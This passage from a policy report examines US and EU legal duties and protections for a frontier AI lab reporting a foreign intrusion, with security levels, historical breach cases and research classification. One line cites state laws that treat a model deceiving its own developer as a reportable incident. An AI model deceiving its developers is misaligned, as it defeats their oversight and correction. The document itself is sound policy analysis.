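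Two further conditions are that the company shares the information for a cybersecurity purpose and first removes personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The guidance lists performance reviews and disciplinary records as examples of information unlikely to be related.

These conditions fit hacking better than spying by an employee. The act defines a threat as an action "on or through an information system", which covers an employee who copies files. It probably doesn't cover one who memorizes a training method and describes it to a handler in person. The lab may still report that employee to the FBI, since the act doesn't restrict the reporting of suspected crimes, but any legal protection for the report would have to come from outside the act.

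Distillation also fits the existing definitions poorly, because merely breaching a consumer product's terms of service does not count as a threat. Daniel told Roll Call that those definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but that Congress should add terms for threats such as distillation attacks. The existing definitions already cover an ordinary break-in by a foreign intelligence service.

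When the sharing qualifies, officials must withhold the information from freedom-of-information requests, and the lab keeps its trade-secret rights and may mark the information as proprietary. Qualifying exchanges of threat information with competitors do not violate antitrust law.

The act also protects a company from being sued for sharing the information. According to the guidance, a company that goes straight to another federal agency generally does not get this protection, even if the agency forwards everything to Homeland Security at once. Later conversations about an indicator the company has already shared are an exception. A lab that wants both the protection and the FBI's help would therefore do well to use the portal first and call the FBI immediately afterward. The protection covers only the act of sharing, so customers whose data the intruder took could still sue the lab for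 poor security.

### What officials may do with it

The 2015 act lets officials use the information only for listed purposes. They may use it to protect computer systems and to identify the source of a threat. They may also use it to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, or a serious threat to a child, and to prosecute certain crimes, including fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. The list does not mention deciding who should run or own a company, but some of its wording is broad. An official who thought a stolen model would soon help somebody build a weapon of mass destruction could plausibly claim to be responding to a specific threat of death.

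The most important protection for a lab afraid of regulation is in the U.S. Code, which bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using the shared information "to regulate, including an enforcement action, the lawful activities" of a company. If a lab reports that hackers got in through a contractor's account, a regulator can't rely on that report to fine the lab for lawful but careless supervision of contractors. Because the protection covers only lawful activities, a lab whose report revealed that it had broken the law would have a much weaker claim to it.

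The bar also has an exception for making rules. An agency with authority specifically over cybersecurity may let the information "inform the development or implementation of regulations" for computer systems. The agency could not punish the lab for the contractor's account, but it could cite the incident when writing a rule on contractors' access for every lab. The act gives no agency new power to write such rules, so the exception matters only where another law has done so. Still, the bar offers little reassurance to a lab that fears mandatory security rules, because officials may use reports to write them. The bar also does not stop Congress from passing a law.

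The act creates no duty to share information, and a company is not liable under it for choosing not to participate. Agencies may not make a federal contract conditional on sharing threat information.

### Is the act still in force?

The act is still in force, but only temporarily. It expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods in temporary government funding bills. The latest extension runs until December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the annual defense bill to extend the protections through 2035.

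A long extension has support in both parties. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, who wants an amendment barring the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. His dispute with the other sponsors has nothing to do with AI labs. In October, Roll Call reported little sign that the standoff would end in the current Congress.

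A lapse would pose little risk to a lab that shares information before the deadline, because the U.S. Code keeps the act's provisions in effect for information shared while it was in force. Sharing during a lapse would be riskier. One Senate bill would have protected companies retroactively for the 2025 gap, which suggests that its sponsors thought the gap was a problem. Daniel had not seen much change among companies that already shared information, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new ones from sharing.

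### CIRCIA, the reporting law that is still waiting

The 2015 act never requires a company to report, but the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) soon will require some companies to do so. A covered company will have to tell CISA about a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and Mascellino found it still pending on November 10.

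It is not yet settled whether CIRCIA will cover AI labs. The law applies to companies in critical infrastructure sectors, and the government's list of those sectors includes information technology but not AI. The 2024 draft rule would have covered most companies in a listed sector that were too big to count as small businesses, so the largest labs would probably have had to report as information technology companies. But many commenters wanted a narrower scope, and the final rule had not been published during the review.

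CIRCIA has its own limits on using reports to regulate the companies that make them, so a lab that reported would have some protection. But the law would also make it riskier for a lab not to report, because CISA could demand information from a covered company it believed had failed to report, and back the demand with a subpoena.

### What the state AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law aimed specifically at frontier labs. All three require a lab to report a "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena point out that they define the term identically, with four categories. One covers unauthorized access to or theft of a model's weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. Two others also require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

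If a foreign government copied a lab's best model, the lab would therefore have no duty to tell the state unless somebody was hurt. None of the categories covers the theft of algorithmic secrets as such. Arnold and Llerena think the threshold is far too high and that labs should have to report model theft even when it has harmed nobody.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It gives a lab 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report does not go to the public and is exempt from the state's public records law. But state officials may pass it to the federal government, so a lab cannot rely on reporting to the state to avoid federal involvement.

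New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Reports under the act go to the state and are due within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027.

Arnold and Llerena say that existing laws require reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary. They also complain that some of these laws restrict what states may do with labs' separate assessments of their internal AI use, which could leave important information "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". A lab that worries about federal control might see these restrictions as an advantage.

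### The European duty

The European Union's rules come closer to requiring a report of an intrusion. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including American companies that offer them in Europe, must report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The act's definition of a serious incident focuses on harm, such as death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. But the code of practice that the EU published in 2025 to help companies comply also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, and sets a five-day deadline for a first report. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act also lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries under a suitable agreement, so the US government could learn of an intrusion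 that a lab had reported only to the EU.

### One intrusion under each law

Suppose that in the first week of December 2026 an American lab finds a foreign intelligence service in its research network. The intruders have read research notes and training code. Nobody has been hurt, and the lab has no proof that the intruders took any model weights.

| Law | Must the lab report? | What protection would it have? |
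|---|---|---|
| 2015 sharing act | No | Limits on regulatory use and public release; a shield against lawsuits over the sharing if it uses the portal |
| CIRCIA | No, because the duty has not begun | None from a mandatory report yet; a voluntary one can use the 2015 act |
| California SB 53 | No, because there was no death or injury | The 2015 act covers threat information that it chooses to share with the state |
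| New York RAISE Act | No; not in force, and the same definition would exclude it | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, for the same reasons | As in California |
| EU AI Act and code | Arguably, if the breach is serious enough | EU confidentiality rules, but not the American limits on regulatory use |

None of the five American laws requires this lab to tell anyone about the intrusion, but it might have to for other reasons. Defense contracts often require companies to report breaches that affect military information, and a publicly traded company has to tell investors about a breach it considers material. If the intruders took customers' personal data, state breach-notification laws would probably apply too.

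Proof that the weights had been stolen would make little difference to the lab's duty to report in America. SB 53 would still not require a report unless the theft led to an injury. The duty under the European code would be much stronger. The biggest change would come from CIRCIA. If its final rule covered the lab, the same intrusion a year later could require a report within 72 hours.

If the lab decided to report, it would be safest to do so before December 11. It would send the attackers' methods and a short description of the stolen files through the portal, with unrelated personal details removed and the material marked as proprietary, and then call the FBI. It would have good legal protection against a regulator using that information to punish it for lawful conduct.

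### What the limits do not reach

However, the lab most fears officials who can do more than fine it. The information could soon reach some of them at Commerce, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Under the U.S. Code, nothing in the 2015 act affects authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities, or changes an agency's authority to protect "the national security of the United States". If officials concluded that a foreign intelligence service could steal the lab's next model, they could consider export controls or other national-security measures.

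A lab's lawyers could argue that this would be an improper use of the report, since the act bars agencies from using shared information for purposes not on its list. The government could point to the national-security clause, or argue that it was responding to a cybersecurity threat, which is on the list. It might not need either argument, because the limits apply only to what the lab handed over, not to what officials find out for themselves. Once the National Security Agency knew which foreign service to watch, it might collect its own evidence of the theft, and the act would not restrict how officials used that evidence. A lab that challenged the resulting order would have to show that the order was based on its report, and the records that could prove this might well be classified.

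## Mandatory security rules, and what other industries show

Officials may draw on a lab's report when they write security rules, so a lab considering a report has reason to ask what those rules would require and how likely they are. Mandatory rules are probably the mildest of the four feared outcomes, but they could range from a yearly audit to moving research into windowless buildings.

### The five security levels

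Most detailed proposals for such rules use the five security levels that RAND (2024) set out in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. Each level pairs a kind of attacker with measures that should stop it. Level 1 covers amateurs, and each higher level adds measures to those of the levels below.

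| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Multifactor login, secure email, a limited number of systems holding the weights |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Fewer people with access to the weights, guarded or locked data centers, two independent layers of defense |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors, four layers |
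| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Weights on a network with no outside connection (except copies that serve users), supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The difference between levels 4 and 5 depends mainly on how badly a government wants the model. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year but give top priority to only a handful. A lab whose models matter a great deal to a rival state should expect to be the target of one of those.

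The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2, and disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought the level 3 measures would keep out anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some said the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, and others called that unnecessary or unworkable. The measures that would reduce productivity the most were also the most controversial, so a regulator who imposed them could not claim expert consensus.

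### SL5

In 2024, RAND judged that no lab could yet reach Level 5 (usually called SL5) because some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and that labs would probably need help from the national security agencies to get there. In March 2025, a nonprofit called the SL5 Task Force began trying to make it possible. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group wants labs to be able to turn on SL5 within three to six months of choosing to, but isn't asking them to turn it on now.

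*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the group's rules, designed to withstand an operation with about 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. Under the draft, a lab would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, the weights would sit in even more isolated "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Physical limits on the connections would stop anyone from sending out a file as large as a model, even if every other defense failed. Staff who needed to move more data than the limit allowed would have to carry it on encrypted drives. According to the draft, this might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centers.

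The buildings would follow the government's standards for SCIFs. They would have no windows unless safety codes required them, no wireless devices, and shielding against radio signals. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearance levels could enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. Much of this resembles the measures Aschenbrenner expected the government to impose.

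The important difference is that the company would run the system itself. Its security chief, not a government official, would approve the buildings, and the company would vet its own employees. But Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure private vetting is good enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service. They list government involvement as an open question, perhaps through classified contracts or new legal powers. A lab that wanted the strongest protection might therefore have to ask the government to get involved, even if nobody had broken into it.

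Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, according to its acknowledgments, though they may not endorse all of it. So the labs are at least helping to design the kind of regime they supposedly fear.

The labs are still a long way from SL5. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk given that May, that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. The Financial Times' report, a year and a half later, still put OpenAI and Anthropic no higher than level 3. These are estimates by different outsiders, but they suggest that security improved slowly while the models improved very quickly.

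### What each step would cost

Nobody seems to have published the full cost of meeting any of the levels. The labs offer little help, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of the resources its security needs.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that an outside audit of a lab's safety and security would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for the most basic kind and $1 million or more for a deeper one. Continuous checking might cost several million dollars a year. These sums are trivial for a frontier lab, but they don't include the cost of fixing what the inspectors find.

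At the other end, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. It wants the government to pay much of that and own the buildings, and thinks the data centers are unlikely to exist without government support. It points out that a lab suffers only part of the harm when someone steals its model, and shares Aschenbrenner's worry that a lab falls behind if it tightens security alone. A lab that wants to be secure might therefore prefer a rule that also binds its competitors.

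The effect on staffing is harder to put in dollars. Formal security clearances are open only to US citizens, and Thiergart said that some of the labs' many foreign staff might be irreplaceable. She also thought that clearances take too long for the AI industry and that few frontier engineers would agree to move to a remote desert site.

No one has measured how much research would slow down, either. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 post by a researcher at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes how researchers would have to wait for approval before running experiments or using new tools, see fewer of other teams' results, and have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with. The author expects safety research to suffer the most, because much of it consists of giving many people access to the newest model and seeing how it behaves, but still thinks tighter security is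 worth the slowdown.

One concern in the post was that researchers under strict security couldn't use the latest models to speed up their own work. This would be a much larger loss in late 2026 than when the post came out. To avoid this loss, the SL5 draft lets models write and run experiments in confined parts of the isolated network. That might preserve much of the speedup, but no lab has tried it at full scale.

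Protecting algorithmic secrets could be even more disruptive than protecting weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate five-level scale for them. It identifies 44 ways to steal such secrets, some of which require only a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The main defense is to limit how many people know the whole of any important method. At the top two levels, a lab might have to restrict where its researchers travel, whether they work from home and whom they talk to. Rules that protected only the weights would be much less disruptive, but they would not have protected what the hacker stole from OpenAI in 2023.

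### How other industries enforce security

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how the United States gets companies in other industries to protect themselves. The RAND team compared seven sets of rules by its own count, though one of its lists has eight. They cover nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electric grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. The team also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. Relatively few of them worked at labs, and some officials didn't want to talk during a change of administration. There was too little public data to establish which rules produce the best security, so the study is more useful for understanding what makes companies comply.

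Companies often don't comply with security rules unless somebody checks. The US health department at first relied mainly on health care companies to assess their own security. When it began to audit a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic protections. The Pentagon also let its contractors vouch for themselves, and audits in 2019 found that some didn't even use multifactor login. This is a reason to doubt that AI labs' voluntary promises would be enough.

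But checking compliance takes people. At one point the department had only 60 investigators for the more than a million organizations that have to follow the health privacy rules. The program that approves cloud services for federal use fell so far behind that some agencies used unapproved services. There are few frontier labs, so inspectors could get to know each one well, which would make the rules better suited to each lab and harder to evade.

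Regulators in these industries seldom used their harshest penalties. When a company failed an inspection, they usually gave it a list of problems and a deadline, and saved fines for serious, repeated or deliberate violations. An AI lab's first inspection would probably not end in a shutdown.

### Four models for AI

Mitch and colleagues describe four approaches that could work for AI:

- **Government-enforced standards.** Congress would give a body in the Commerce Department power over developers of high-risk models. It could inspect labs, have government hackers test them, and stop them from training or releasing a model.
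- **Authorization for federal use.** A lab would have to meet security standards only if it wanted federal agencies to use its models.
- **Industry certification.** The labs would set up their own organization to write standards, send in auditors and expose members that failed.
- **Voluntary cooperation.** The government would share intelligence, help to vet staff and test defenses, but wouldn't impose general security standards.

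They don't recommend any one approach. The first would give the best protection against foreign states and impose the heaviest burden, and the fourth would do the reverse. In their view, the choice should depend mostly on how dangerous officials think AI is. A lab that reports an intrusion could therefore affect the choice, because the report could change officials' minds about the danger.

The first approach comes closest to what a lab might fear. In the illustrative version, the strictest rules apply to any developer that uses more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model. It would have to report unauthorized access within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt, which the state AI laws don't require. Late reporting could bring a fine of $100,000 to $500,000. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the problem continued.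 The suggested cap on the total is a share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent, so a lab with revenue of $10 billion would pay at most $200 million. An order to stop training its next model could easily cost it more.

Even this version sets standards that generally correspond to SL3 and SL4, not SL5, so the toughest general regime in the study would still leave the labs exposed to a state's top-priority operations. The model for federal use includes SL5, but only for AI that handles Secret or Top Secret data, and a lab could avoid that requirement by turning down the work.

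Besides the risk to innovation, the authors warn that overly strict rules could shut out small companies and help competitors in countries such as China. They also worry that companies might follow a checklist instead of thinking about security. The evidence is strongest for the harm to small companies, some of which have given up defense work because they couldn't afford the security requirements. This matters little for OpenAI or Google, which could afford such requirements and might even gain if smaller competitors couldn't. Strict rules could plausibly slow innovation at rich labs, but the study doesn't measure that effect.

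Officials would also need a standard to enforce. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes many of the government's technical standards, has issued a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), but it covers AI and cybersecurity in general. In June 2026, *AI Integrity* (2026) was still urging NIST to develop voluntary security standards specifically for frontier developers. The SL5 draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare. If Congress passed a law the week after an intrusion, regulators could demand reports and basic protections fairly soon, but they would not have a finished rulebook for stopping foreign states.

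### Five intrusions that became public

The industries that RAND studied show what security rules look like, but they give less evidence about whether a single break-in would produce them. Several regimes followed a long series of failures. After a blackout in 1965 cut off power to more than 30 million people, the government recommended voluntary measures for the electric grid. Congress didn't make the standards mandatory until 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The rules for nuclear and chemical plants, by contrast, were meant to prevent disasters that hadn't happened yet.

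Five well-known intrusions are a more direct test of the fear of government control. Foreign states appear to have carried out four of them, and criminals carried out the fifth.

| Intrusion | Attacker | Who revealed it | Main government response | Time it took | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2010 | Hackers in China | Google, on January 12, 2010 | Diplomatic protest, no security rules | Same day | There was no rule to last |
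| SolarWinds, 2020 | Russia's foreign intelligence service | FireEye, a security company that was also a victim, on December 13, 2020 | Executive order of May 12, 2021, on the security of software that the government buys | 5 months | In part; the White House withdrew the main demand on suppliers in January 2026 |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | DarkSide, a criminal group | Colonial, within about a day of the attack on May 7, 2021 | Binding directive to pipeline companies, announced on May 27, 2021 | Under 3 weeks | Yes, through repeated renewals |
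| Microsoft email, 2023 | Storm-0558, a Chinese group | Microsoft, on July 11, 2023, after the State Department noticed it | Critical public report of April 2, 2024, no binding rules | Almost 9 months | The government dismissed the board behind the report in January 2025 |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Chinese state hackers | The Wall Street Journal, in late September 2024 | Ruling of January 16, 2025, that phone companies must secure their networks | Under 4 months | No; the regulator withdrew it on November 20, 2025 |

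The attack on Google is probably the closest example of what a frontier lab would face. The hackers stole intellectual property from a leading technology company and tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. Google announced the attack itself, said that at least 20 other large companies had been targeted, and said it was working with the US authorities. Hillary Clinton, then the secretary of state, asked China for an explanation. A few weeks later, the Washington Post reported that Google had asked the National Security Agency for help. The government didn't take control of Google's security or tell it how to protect its code. In 2012 the Senate considered a bill on the security of critical infrastructure. Its sponsors made its mandatory standards voluntary, but the bill still failed, with the US Chamber of Commerce opposed. President Obama then issued an executive order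 that led to a voluntary framework.

Russian spies hid a backdoor in an update to SolarWinds' network management software. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the spies used the backdoor to get into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. FireEye uncovered the operation after finding the hackers in its own network. Within hours of FireEye's announcement, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the software. The executive order came five months later, and in a September 2022 memo the White House budget office told agencies to get signed statements from software suppliers that they followed secure practices. The requirement applied only to companies that sold to the government. The budget office dropped it in January 2026 and left each agency to decide what to ask for. RAND had proposed building on that memo in its model for federal use.

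FireEye admitted that state hackers had stolen its own tools, and the government didn't take control of the company. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief for misleading investors about the company's defenses, but a judge threw out most of the case and the agency dropped the rest in November 2025. It also fined four other victims in 2024 for playing down what the hackers had done to them.

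Colonial Pipeline carries almost half of the fuel that the East Coast uses. When criminals locked its office computers and demanded a ransom, the company shut down the pipeline for several days, and some gas stations ran out of fuel. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been in charge of pipeline security for almost 20 years but had relied on voluntary guidelines. After the attack, it ordered the main pipeline companies to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours and to have a security coordinator on call at all times. A second directive in July required specific protections. Companies complained that these were too rigid, and in 2022 the TSA let them choose how to achieve the required results. It proposed a permanent rule in November 2024.

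In the Microsoft case, Chinese hackers used a stolen signing key to read email that the company hosted for 22 organizations. They accessed the accounts of the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents, found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. The board could not order one. Microsoft promised reforms, gave customers more of the records that help detect intruders, and kept supplying the government. Few companies have received such a harsh official verdict on their security, yet it came without any binding rules.

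Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese hackers, broke into at least nine American telecoms companies. They collected call records and, in some cases, reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Four days before President Biden left office, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already required phone companies to secure their networks. Industry groups asked the new commission to reverse the ruling, and it did, by two votes to one. The majority said the ruling had misread the law and that the companies had agreed to improve their defenses voluntarily.

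### Why some cases led to binding rules

How quickly the government acted depended largely on the legal power it already had. The TSA could issue its directive within weeks because Congress had already allowed it to make emergency security orders without the usual public comment period. The White House could set conditions for software because the government was the customer. After the Microsoft intrusion, no agency had clear authority over the security of cloud companies in general, and no general rule followed.

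A frontier lab's position is more like Microsoft's than Colonial's. No federal agency has general power to set a lab's security standards, and RAND's strictest model would require a new law. Officials would probably find it easiest to attach conditions to government contracts. They might also extend a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, as the FCC did with the wiretapping law. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 shows that this could realistically happen to labs.

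Visible harm also seems to make mandatory rules more likely. People noticed when they couldn't buy gasoline or lost power in the blackouts. The theft of a model, like the theft of Google's code, would cause no such disruption, at least until somebody used the model to hurt people. But Salt Typhoon led to a ruling without disrupting anyone's phone service, so visible harm isn't always necessary. It may matter more for whether a rule survives.

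Industry lobbying helped defeat the 2012 bill and reverse the FCC's ruling. The pipeline companies won more flexibility but didn't get rid of the directives. Their case for voluntary measures was weaker because such measures had just failed publicly. A lab that had lost its best model would have the same problem if it asked Congress to trust its internal policies.

The change of administration in January 2025 ended the FCC's ruling and the review board within a year, and the requirement for signed statements from software suppliers soon afterward. The pipeline directives survived. Rules can also disappear without a change of president. Mitch and colleagues note that the security rules for chemical plants lapsed in 2023, when the law behind them expired. Senator Rand Paul had blocked a quick extension of that law, and he is now holding up the long-term renewal of the 2015 sharing act. A lab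 that fears a permanent regime should consider how often these regimes have ended.

In all five cases, the victims stayed private and kept running their own businesses. Where binding rules followed, they applied to a whole industry or to everyone who sold software to the government, not just to the company that had come forward. Such rules would hurt a lab less than rules aimed at it alone, because its American competitors would have to slow down too.

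### How much five cases can show

These cases suggest that a state's theft of information, even a very embarrassing one, doesn't usually lead to lasting security rules for the industry. The only rules that clearly lasted followed a criminal attack that stopped the flow of fuel. But five cases are too few to separate the effects of legal power, visible harm, lobbying and elections. Colonial had both visible harm and an agency ready to act, so it can't show which mattered more. It also came only five months after SolarWinds, when officials were already alarmed.

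The sample is also biased. These intrusions are famous partly because the government responded to them or the press covered them for months. If a company reported a break-in to the FBI in confidence and nothing else happened, outsiders would probably never hear of it, so these cases likely exaggerate how often an ordinary report leads to new rules. They are also all American, and adding the Dutch government's takeover of operations at DigiNotar, a hacked internet security company, would make the list look more frightening.

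The largest uncertainty is how officials see AI. Google's code was valuable in 2010, but officials didn't talk about it the way they now talk about frontier models, which some compare to nuclear weapons. If they believe the comparison, the nuclear industry may be a better guide than Google or Microsoft. Nuclear operators need a license to run a plant, and the government imposed security rules on them without waiting for a theft.

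## Classifying AI research

Security rules govern how a lab guards its work, while classification lets the government decide who may see it. In late 2026, something close to classification happened in one field of AI research, though nobody had reported an intrusion.

### The pause in cryptography research

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects internet traffic. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that the companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies do not plan to publish their methods.

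Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). They said the agency was also considering rules that would require government clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also describes the request, but says it is unclear whether every lab complied.

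This is the closest case on record to what a lab might fear. Companies told the government something in confidence, and officials responded by trying to restrict their research. But the companies had reported a discovery with obvious value to spies, and officials might not respond to a break-in the same way. The companies also seem to have agreed to the pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about encryption, which he called a special case.

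### Could the government have ordered it?

The US government has four main legal ways to make research secret, and none clearly covers research that a lab does with its own staff and money.

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs ordinary classification. It lets officials classify information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for the government. Eligible subjects include cryptology and scientific matters related to national security, so much AI research would qualify by topic. But a training method that a lab invented for itself does not belong to the government, so officials can't classify it under the order. A president could rewrite the order, but *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI, finds no standing authority to classify AI research and concludes that Congress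 would have to create it.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventors. If an agency thinks that publishing an invention in a patent application would harm national security, the patent office can impose a secrecy order. It then withholds the patent, and an inventor who reveals the invention can go to prison for up to two years. An order lasts one year, but the government may renew it repeatedly (Federal Register, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported 132 new orders in fiscal 2017, including 39 on private inventions in which the government had no property interest. The Federation also reported that a year later 5,792 orders were in force, the most in more than two decades, and that the criteria for imposing them were not public.

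An AI lab could receive a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act today, but it could easily avoid one by not applying for a patent. Labs already keep many of their best methods as trade secrets, so the act does not cover most of what a foreign spy would want.

The Atomic Energy Act is much more powerful. It covers data on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, and on making nuclear material or using it to produce energy. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private company or a university produced it and no official has seen it. If a model generated a new bomb design, the act would presumably cover the design, but it does not cover the methods used to build the model. To cover those methods, Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI, and Mark and Scher treat the nuclear one as a ready precedent.

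The remaining route is a contract, in which a company accepts the government's rules in exchange for its money or secrets. LIS Technologies, a private company developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers, told Science Times (2025) that it expected the government to classify its technology. It had a contract with the Department of Energy, so it was already converting its building in Tennessee into a secret facility and applying for clearances for its leaders and all its technical staff.

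A contract is the most realistic route to classifying an AI lab's research, since it needs no new law and labs already want government business. Its restrictions normally apply only to work done under it, so a lab could keep a classified project in one building and publish research from another. The cryptography pause also depended on consent, as far as outsiders can tell. But it is hard to say how freely a company consents when other parts of the government can switch off its models or label it a supply-chain risk.

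Export controls can have some of the same effects as classification, because they can require a lab to get a license before sharing technology with foreigners, including its own foreign employees. But they generally exempt published research, so they are a poor way to stop a lab from publishing, as the NSA learned in the 1970s.

### KMS Fusion

The government once classified a private company's research, and the company stayed in business for a while afterward. Wellerstein's *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008) records the memories of the company's chief scientist.

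In the late 1960s Brueckner had a grant from the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge of nuclear matters, to study laser fusion. Scientists abroad had published work on heating fusion fuel with lasers. In Brueckner's computer model, a laser could instead crush a tiny sphere of fuel until it fused, which might lead to a small and cheap reactor. A hydrogen bomb also works by compressing its fuel. Brueckner knew how this worked because he had consulted for the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 1953.

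Brueckner took the idea to KMS Industries, a company he advised. In 1969 the commission's security officials told him his work was classified and he had to stop. He and the head of KMS, Keeve Siegel, appealed to the commissioners, who eventually let the company go ahead under security restrictions. A new subsidiary, KMS Fusion, hired about 40 scientists in Michigan. Brueckner's papers suggest that they all had to be American citizens, though he did not remember such a rule when Wellerstein asked him.

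The restrictions put the company at a disadvantage against the government's own laboratories. In 1972 scientists from the Livermore weapons laboratory published a paper on laser compression in *Nature*. This upset Brueckner, who could not have published the same things himself while they were classified.

In 1974 KMS Fusion announced it had produced neutrons from fusion, but its early calculations had underestimated the laser energy needed for ignition by a factor of about a thousand. Brueckner left that year because of the technical problems, Siegel died in 1975 while testifying to Congress, and new investors were very hard to find. Brueckner later thought the commission had been strict but fair, and had delayed the company by only a few months. Wellerstein notes that Brueckner's letters from the time give a different impression.

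So the physics seems to have hurt KMS Fusion far more than the secrecy did. The secrecy lasted much longer. According to Physics Today, the Department of Energy lifted parts of it in December 1993 and acknowledged that work published abroad often duplicated results the US had kept secret.

The commission could stop Brueckner because his work fell under the Atomic Energy Act. He also had a classified contract and knew how the hydrogen bomb worked. None of these conditions would apply to an AI researcher at a lab that had never done secret work.

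### The NSA and the cryptographers

The NSA had less power when it tried to restrain academic cryptography. In the mid-1970s, university researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. Until then, the agency had a near-monopoly on cryptography in America.

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that an upcoming conference might violate the export rules for weapons, which also covered cryptography. Martin Hellman of Stanford, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, took the letter to the university's lawyers. The lawyers thought he could legally speak but that his students would be harder to defend if they were prosecuted. At the conference that October, Hellman presented the students' work himself while they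 stood beside him, and nobody was prosecuted.

In 1978 the government then imposed secrecy orders on George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and on a group of inventors in Seattle who had designed a voice scrambler. They went to the press, and the government lifted both orders before the end of the year. Meanwhile, Justice Department lawyers had concluded that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing cryptographic ideas.

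The agency's director, Bobby Inman, began to negotiate instead. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication, and said they could ignore its advice. Davida, who sat on the committee, objected even to that. Public-key cryptography later became a standard part of web security. In the 1990s the government also fought to restrict the export of encryption software, but it largely gave up in 2000.

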